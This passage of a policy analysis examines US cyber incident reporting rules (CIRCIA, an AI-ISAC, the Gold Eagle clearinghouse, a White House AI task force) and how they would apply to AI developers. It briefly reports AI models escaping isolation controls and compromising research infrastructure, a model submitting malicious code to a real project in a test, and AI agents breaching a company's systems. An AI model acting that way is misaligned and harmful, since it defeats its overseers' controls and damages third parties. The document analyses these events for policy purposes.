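Companies can ignore the AI playbook without consequences, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require them to report serious cyber incidents. The law was a response to two attacks. In 2020, Russian spies got into federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds software, and in 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line. The attacks raised concerns that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*.

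In the act, Congress set deadlines of 72 hours for reporting an incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment, but left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count. CISA proposed a rule to settle both questions on April 4, 2024. It has since sent a final version to the White House, but that version isn't public yet, so the 2024 text is still the best guide.

### Who would have to report

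CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) covers any organization in a critical infrastructure sector that either is too big to count as a small business under federal rules for its industry or meets one of 16 sector criteria, most of which apply regardless of size. The sector criteria cover organizations such as hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems serving more than 3,300 people, banks, and defense contractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA*. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 72,000 of them are defense contractors and subcontractors.

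The proposed regulation doesn't mention AI in any of its 20 sections, but a large AI developer would probably have to report anyway. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and a large developer would exceed the size threshold. It could also meet the sector criteria, one of which covers any company that knowingly provides software or IT services to the federal government. Another covers makers of software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources", which seems to describe a coding agent that runs commands on a customer's machine. A developer could still argue that it doesn't belong to any of the sectors, but that would be hard to argue if it sold its models to federal agencies.

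A proposal from August 2026 would remove most of the doubt about whether CIRCIA's reporting rule covers AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the sector would include developers, model weights, data centers and specialized chips. The nonprofit argues that many other sectors now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that at least the most advanced models would one day count as critical infrastructure, perhaps through an existing sector such as IT. He also expected agencies to fight over who would lead, and noted that the space and cloud industries had asked for the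 same status.

Designation would bring companies free federal services and threat intelligence. Under the proposed rule, it would probably also require every AI company above the small-business limit to report to CISA, though it would not change what they had to report.

### What counts as a substantial cyber incident

The proposal starts from nearly the same definition of an incident that CISA uses elsewhere, but in CIRCIA Congress excluded events that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardize a system or its information. CISA's text follows the statute, so an event has to have done so actually, and without lawful authority. Most near misses therefore fall outside the rule. The incident must then lead to at least one of four results:

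1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organization's system or network;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations, or deliver goods or services;
4. unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider, other data host or supply chain.

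The third and fourth results have no qualifier like "substantial" or "serious", so a literal reading would cover even a brief disruption or a small leak through a vendor. This helps explain why companies fear having to report trivial events.

For the first three results, the cause doesn't matter, but the event must still meet the basic definition of a cyber incident, which includes the words "without lawful authority". A malfunction in an AI system may therefore not be covered.

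The proposal excludes lawful activities by US government bodies, mere threats of disruption made for extortion, and incidents that someone causes in good faith "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator". The last exclusion is for security testing. Federal agencies that already report to CISA under another law don't have to report twice, and a few organizations that run the internet's naming system are exempt.

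### The report and the penalties

The 72 hours begin when an organization "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. The report must describe the affected systems, the dates, the effects on operations, the flaws the attacker exploited, the attacker's techniques and the organization's defenses. It should also include any malicious software the organization has kept and anything that might identify the attacker. An organization has to supply only the information it has, but it must send updates until the incident is over. It must preserve its records for two years after its last required report.

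The required contents have no separate place for the hostile prompt or the model's architecture, though the playbook's checklist includes both. A model's name and version could go under the products in which the flaw was found. CISA could ask for more, because the proposal also requires "any other data or information" that its web form calls for. It could probably add a question about AI without rewriting the definitions. Mascellino notes that CISA has not said whether the voluntary form it updated in November 2026 will serve this purpose.

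If CISA has reason to believe an organization failed to report, it can request information and then, after at least 72 hours, issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and CISA can refer federal contractors for possible exclusion from government work. Deliberately false statements are a crime, but the proposed text sets no fine just for reporting late. CISA can't subpoena state and local governments, which own many water utilities, so it would have little power to make them report.

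CIRCIA protects companies that report. Regulators generally can't use information obtained solely from a report against the company, courts can't admit the report as evidence, and the public can't obtain it through records requests. Unlike the protections in the 2015 information-sharing law, these cover the whole report, so a company doesn't need to check whether each detail is a "cyber threat indicator". A company that waits for a subpoena loses these protections for whatever it hands over.

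### Three incidents under the proposed text

CISA has not ruled on any of the following cases. The answers come from applying the 2024 proposed rule, and the final rule could change them.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. The agents reached meeting records, salary details and internal chats about advanced models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said Cathedral had also reached some customer contact and account records, but no model weights, AI system code or customer conversations.

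If the rule covers Anthropic, the company's duty to report would depend mainly on the exclusion for security testing. Without that exclusion, the incident would probably qualify under the fourth result, because the agents reached nonpublic information through a vendor's product. The fourth result doesn't require a minimum amount of data.

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which offers to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Because that offer is open to many researchers, it may not be a "specific request". Anthropic could also invite tests only of systems it owned or operated, which might not include the vendor's. The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral acted in good faith. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it did, while Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. If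 Anthropic's account is right, Anthropic would probably have had to report within 72 hours, a duty it would not have had if the exclusion applies. Anthropic informed federal officials anyway. Cathedral would have no duty in either case, because only the organization that experiences an incident has to report it.

For the second case, suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a water utility serving 20,000 people and stops its pumps for a day. The utility would clearly have to report. If it knew that AI was involved, it might mention this when describing the attacker's techniques. The developer of the criminal's model would not have to report, even if it had logs of the whole attack, because the incident happened to somebody else. If the utility's own AI system had instead stopped the pumps by mistake, the effect on customers would be the same, but the utility would probably not have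 to report because there was no unauthorized act.

The third case is a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to the institute, this caused no harm. Probably nobody would have had to report it to CISA. Malicious code that has only been submitted may not have jeopardized any system yet, a volunteer software project is unlikely to be a covered organization, and Anthropic's own systems were not the target. The exclusion for requested testing is not one of the reasons, since the project had not asked for a test. If the project had accepted the code and a bank had been breached through it, the bank would have had to report.

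### What California and New York require instead

Two state laws, by contrast, require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade publication.

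SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior. These incidents need not involve an intruder, but the thresholds are high enough that SB 53 would probably not have required a report in any of the three cases above. In the UK test, for instance, the model acted against a stranger's project rather than its developer's controls, and nobody was hurt. SB 53 covers the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, whereas CIRCIA would probably cover the theft alone.

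Developers can meet SB 53's reporting requirement by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that California's Office of Emergency Services has designated, if they declare their intent to do so. The office can designate one if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's and it is intended to address catastrophic risk. The proposed CIRCIA rule would be a poor candidate. Its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's usual one, but it wouldn't require developers to report a model escaping their control unless there was also a cyber incident.

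### Too many reports, or too many agencies?

Industry's complaints about CIRCIA have little to do with AI. One is that the rule is too broad. At CISA's town halls in June 2026, insurance groups asked CISA to exempt their companies, and the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the rule limited to companies that already report cyber incidents to the nuclear regulator. Others wanted shorter reports, partly because a collection of details about companies' defenses would be a target for theft. A Nebraska power official worried about having to report every time a foreign entity "tickles our firewall", according to CyberScoop.

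The firewall worry seems misplaced, since a blocked ping doesn't jeopardize anything. But the proposed definitions have left companies unsure what to report. EEI (2025), the electric companies' trade association, testified that one member expected to file roughly 65,000 reports through 2033, while CISA had predicted a little over 200,000 in total. The company's figure works out to about 18 reports a day over ten years, which is hard to believe if only "substantial" incidents count. Either the company read the definition far too broadly or CISA wrote it too loosely, and a clearer definition would help in both cases.

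The complaint about duplication is stronger. In 2023 DHS itself counted 52 federal cyber reporting requirements in effect or proposed, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report the same incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Representatives of three infrastructure sectors complained to the Government Accountability Office about conflicting and redundant rules, according to Geller's *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (2026). Jen Easterly, who ran CISA when it proposed the rule, called the combination of CIRCIA's reports to the government and the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on disclosure to shareholders a "recipe for dysfunction", according to The Record's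 *Easterly*.

Under CIRCIA, a company can skip the report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. However, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Schwartz (2025), testifying for the Cybersecurity Coalition, supported CIRCIA's aims but said that CISA had failed to meet Congress's goal of avoiding duplication.

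Officials have mostly replied with assurances. In 2024 Iranga Kahangama of DHS denied that the rule was "simply a land grab" and said the department was working on harmonization, according to Federal News Network's *DHS official details efforts to harmonize cyber incident reporting rules*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*. At the town halls CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. Fein and colleagues therefore expect that harmonization could be limited. The exception will be useless unless CISA signs agreements with other agencies.

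Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting to its public purposes before trying to harmonize it. This approach seems particularly useful for AI. CISA wants early warnings that help other organizations defend themselves. A report about a faulty AI system could serve that purpose as well as a report about an intrusion, but only if its recipients know what to do with it.

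### Three missed dates

| Target for the final rule | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Congress's limit of 18 months after the proposal | CISA missed it |
| May 2026 | The government's regulatory agenda, released in September 2025 | CISA missed it |
| September 2026 | The regulatory agenda of July 2026 | CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1 |

The first delay became public before the deadline passed. In August 2025, the government briefly posted an agenda with the May 2026 date, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* reported the same date when the official version came out on September 4.

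In February 2026 CISA announced town halls to collect more views on the proposal. A lapse in DHS funding that spring delayed them until June, after the May target had passed. CISA blamed several funding lapses for delaying its work on the rule. Industry sources told CyberScoop that the Trump administration's staff cuts at CISA had also contributed. The House Appropriations Committee urged the agency to finish promptly.

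White House review can take up to 90 days, which would run to December 30, 2026, though the White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still pending on November 10, and no publication had been reported by early December. One industry source expected CISA to start with a smaller, simpler rule and perhaps build on it later. Another noted that ChatGPT didn't exist when Congress passed CIRCIA and said CISA had to account for how much AI had changed since then. It is not yet known whether the final text mentions AI.

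## The AI Action Plan's AI-ISAC and revised response playbooks

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's AI strategy. Most of the plan is about keeping the United States ahead of other countries, but two short passages deal with AI security threats and incident response. Their recommendations have no deadlines and again build on cyber institutions. They include a new ISAC and changes to response procedures that CISA had already written.

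### What the plan asked for

DHS would lead the new AI-ISAC, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The center's purpose, as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan, is "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the critical infrastructure sectors. DHS would also give companies guidance on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities, and federal agencies would share their knowledge of AI flaws with companies.

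The plan also called for both federal response playbooks to take account of AI systems. These are separate from the AI playbook that CISA wrote for companies. CISA produced them under Executive Order 14028, President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) describes one for how civilian agencies should handle incidents and another for vulnerabilities. An agency's chief information security officer would have to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Agencies would then revise their own playbooks to match.

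Suppose an agency's AI assistant starts sending citizens' records to the wrong people. The security chief can look for an intruder, but the chief AI officer is more likely to know which model the assistant runs on and what else it can access. The privacy official would know what the agency must do for the people whose records leaked, and CAISI might know whether other models have the same weakness.

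CISA wrote its current incident playbook for malicious activity, so it is not much help when an incident involves no intruder. A revised playbook could cover such incidents without a new law, because the legal definition of an incident for federal agencies already includes some unintentional events. The White House may have had these incidents in mind, since the plan's passage on incident response starts from the possibility that AI systems will fail and does not limit this to attacks.

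Revising the playbooks should have been the easiest of the plan's recommendations to carry out, because CISA already writes them and can give orders to the agencies that use them. But the latest version CISA appears to have published dates from August 2024, eleven months before the plan. CISA may be working on a revision.

### An ISAC for a technology

Most ISACs serve a single industry. Water utilities, for example, run similar pumps and buy from the same suppliers, so a warning from one is usually useful to the rest. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its members might include AI developers, hospitals, banks and power companies, which have little in common except that they make or use AI models. Because they can all run the same model, a bank that learned how the model could be tricked could warn a hospital that would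 never see the bank's alerts today. But much of what a bank reported about an attack would be of no use to a hospital.

The AI-ISAC would also differ from most ISACs because DHS, rather than its members, would lead it. This could get warnings to the government faster, but it may make companies less frank.

Sharing threat information with other ISAC members differs from reporting an incident to the government. A member shares what others need to defend themselves, and can leave out its name, the harm it suffered and the mistakes it made. A government report describes what happened and to whom, and officials can follow it up, count it with others and sometimes act on it. For example, a developer could share a hostile prompt with every member of the AI-ISAC without telling any official that the prompt had already exposed thousands of customers' files. The government would then know about the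 technique but not the incident. Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, a company it covers would still have to report a serious incident to CISA, whatever it had told an ISAC.

AI safety incidents would not fit easily into the center either, since its stated subject is security threats. A water utility whose AI system misread the sensors could warn other members through it only if DHS or the members interpreted "AI-security threat information" broadly.

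### No date for the AI-ISAC

The first detailed news of the center came in February 2026 from Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division and later the agency's acting director. He told reporters that a draft memo on setting it up was "working its way through" other agencies and that there was no timeline. Officials were considering "a couple of different options". They wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did and to keep companies from later needing "a separate, parallel group", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out, there was no report that DHS had founded the AI-ISAC.

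*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response to the plan from the information technology sector's center, IT-ISAC, welcomed the White House's appreciation of threat sharing but argued that existing ISACs should do the work rather than starting from scratch. Using them makes sense because they already have members, staff, rules for confidential information and companies' trust. A hospital that receives a fake email needs much the same help whether AI or a person wrote it. Small utilities may not have anyone with time to attend another group's meetings.

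Others want a dedicated body. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, welcomed the AI-ISAC and the planned DHS guidance. His team had earlier called for a "nervous system" in government to detect AI threats and guide the response to a crisis. Existing ISACs would struggle to do this because each mostly sees what happens in its own sector. An AI developer can see one group of attackers use its model against targets in several sectors at once, as Anthropic saw in the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025. Without a central body, the developer has to work out which ISACs to warn.

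Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told CyberScoop in July 2026 that it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing", or that there might be "something fundamentally different" about AI that calls for other ways of sharing (*White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). AI-enabled phishing probably does belong in the existing centers. The better reason for a new center is attacks on the models themselves, which the developers understand best and which can affect every sector that uses the models. A small AI-ISAC that passed developers' warnings to the sector centers would deal with most of these attacks and add little to anyone's workload.

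### Private talks, from CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Any such center would depend on companies' willingness to share information, and DHS had made that harder by ending the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025, four months before the plan. Federal law generally requires outside groups that advise the government to meet in public and open their records. CIPAC, created in 2006, was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness to officials and competitors without the details appearing in public minutes that hackers could read.

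Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 representatives of the healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications sectors about relations with the government. Interviewees said officials had canceled meetings, stopped attending important industry events and forced out companies' longtime contacts. "The partnership is in suspended animation," a healthcare representative said. Most asked for anonymity, and people with grievances may be more willing to give interviews, but complaints from four sectors are hard to dismiss.

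Written reports could not fully replace these meetings. A utility whose AI system behaves strangely may just want to ask officials and other utilities whether they have seen the same thing, and a private meeting suits that better than a cyber incident form.

In February 2026, Andersen defended replacing CIPAC, saying it "never made any explicit focus on cybersecurity". The replacement would let CISA set up working groups on particular topics, such as undersea cables or the computers that run industrial equipment, and include infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old structure. Under those rules, CISA could presumably also convene a group on AI failures in infrastructure.

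In July 2026, DHS introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace CIPAC, restoring a formal structure for talks between companies and the government after a gap of about 16 months. Companies may not speak as freely in it as they did under CIPAC. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop it was still an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the arrangements the administration had scrapped. Even a well-designed replacement will need time to win back companies that lost their contacts.

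### Gold Eagle collects flaws, not incidents

On July 14, 2026, while the AI-ISAC was still pending, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI models had become so good at finding flaws in code that software makers risked receiving more reports than they could handle, many of them about the same flaw. The clearinghouse brings AI developers and infrastructure operators together to share what they find and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

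President Trump put the Treasury Department in charge of the clearinghouse in a June 2026 executive order, which told the Treasury Secretary to form it with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It is striking that he chose Treasury over CISA, the government's main civilian cyber agency, although Treasury oversees the security of one of the most heavily attacked sectors. At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would handle daily operations or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

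CISA's part became clearer in August, when it and Treasury released the software that receives the reports. Jamison (2026) describes how it works in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, helps check that they are real and weeds out duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to work with software makers on fixes. A senior White House official told The Record, in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, that engineers from government and industry also decide which flaws to fix first. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix flaws.

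None of this creates a channel for AI incidents. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, tells companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. If a hospital's security team used AI to find a flaw in its records software, it could report the flaw to Gold Eagle. If a criminal then used the flaw to break in and lock the records, the hospital would report the attack to CISA through the existing channels.

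Gold Eagle also differs from the guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities that the White House asked DHS for in 2025. Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds, most of which are in ordinary software. Neither Jamison nor Wiley describes a process for flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a chatbot's tendency to obey hostile text.

Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse were overblown, though they thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first. *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, from GovCIO Media, points out that companies also have to trust the clearinghouse with details of unfixed flaws. Much of that trust depends on the 2015 law that Congress keeps renewing for short periods. The White House official told The Record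 that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

Gold Eagle has taken over some of the AI-ISAC's likely work, since it already connects AI developers with infrastructure operators. But operators can't learn from a list of software flaws who is attacking, what they are after or how they use AI. If DHS does set up the AI-ISAC, it would make sense for the center to concentrate on those questions.

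### The White House task force and safety incidents

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of AI risk, one of which is cybersecurity and infrastructure. One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*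 (EconoTimes, 2026).

An incident in July 2026 shows why reporting was on the agenda. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face could report this like any other break-in, but for OpenAI it was an AI safety incident, and only OpenAI could explain how the models had escaped. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more such breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report.

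On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks "without fear of legal consequences", a problem Congress tried to solve with the 2015 law and again with CIRCIA. It also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead and a vice chair of the task force, described progress on these standards.

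The developer standards would be the bigger change, since CISA's arrangements so far don't call for developers to report a model's misbehavior when no intruder is involved. But the meeting produced no rule or new legal protection, and the public account of it does not specify which agency would receive the reports, how quickly developers would have to send them, or whether reporting would be mandatory.

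The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, does not clearly fill the gap. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step commits them to report incidents to the government. The accord may contain reporting terms beyond the commitments Reuters described.

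### Where is CISA?

CISA was missing from the administration's public discussion of the task force as of November 2, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA runs the partnerships through which the government usually reaches those operators, and it would probably have to handle many of the reports that the task force wants to encourage.

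Similar complaints had come earlier in the year. Jen Easterly, CISA's former director, wanted the agency to have the power to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators to find and fix the worst flaws. Daniel told Axios in May that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but now lacked "the bench strength" to do so. This suggests a less political explanation for CISA's absence, which is that staff cuts may have left it with few people to send to another task force.

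The administration can point to Gold Eagle, where CISA has real work to do. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, presented that project as a way to "expand existing security measures". CISA could also be contributing to the task force out of public view, through DHS. But Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and CISA's role there does not answer the experts' worry about who will deal with operators when an incident happens. That question will fall partly to CISA's next director. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, whose Senate hearing was due on November 19, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*
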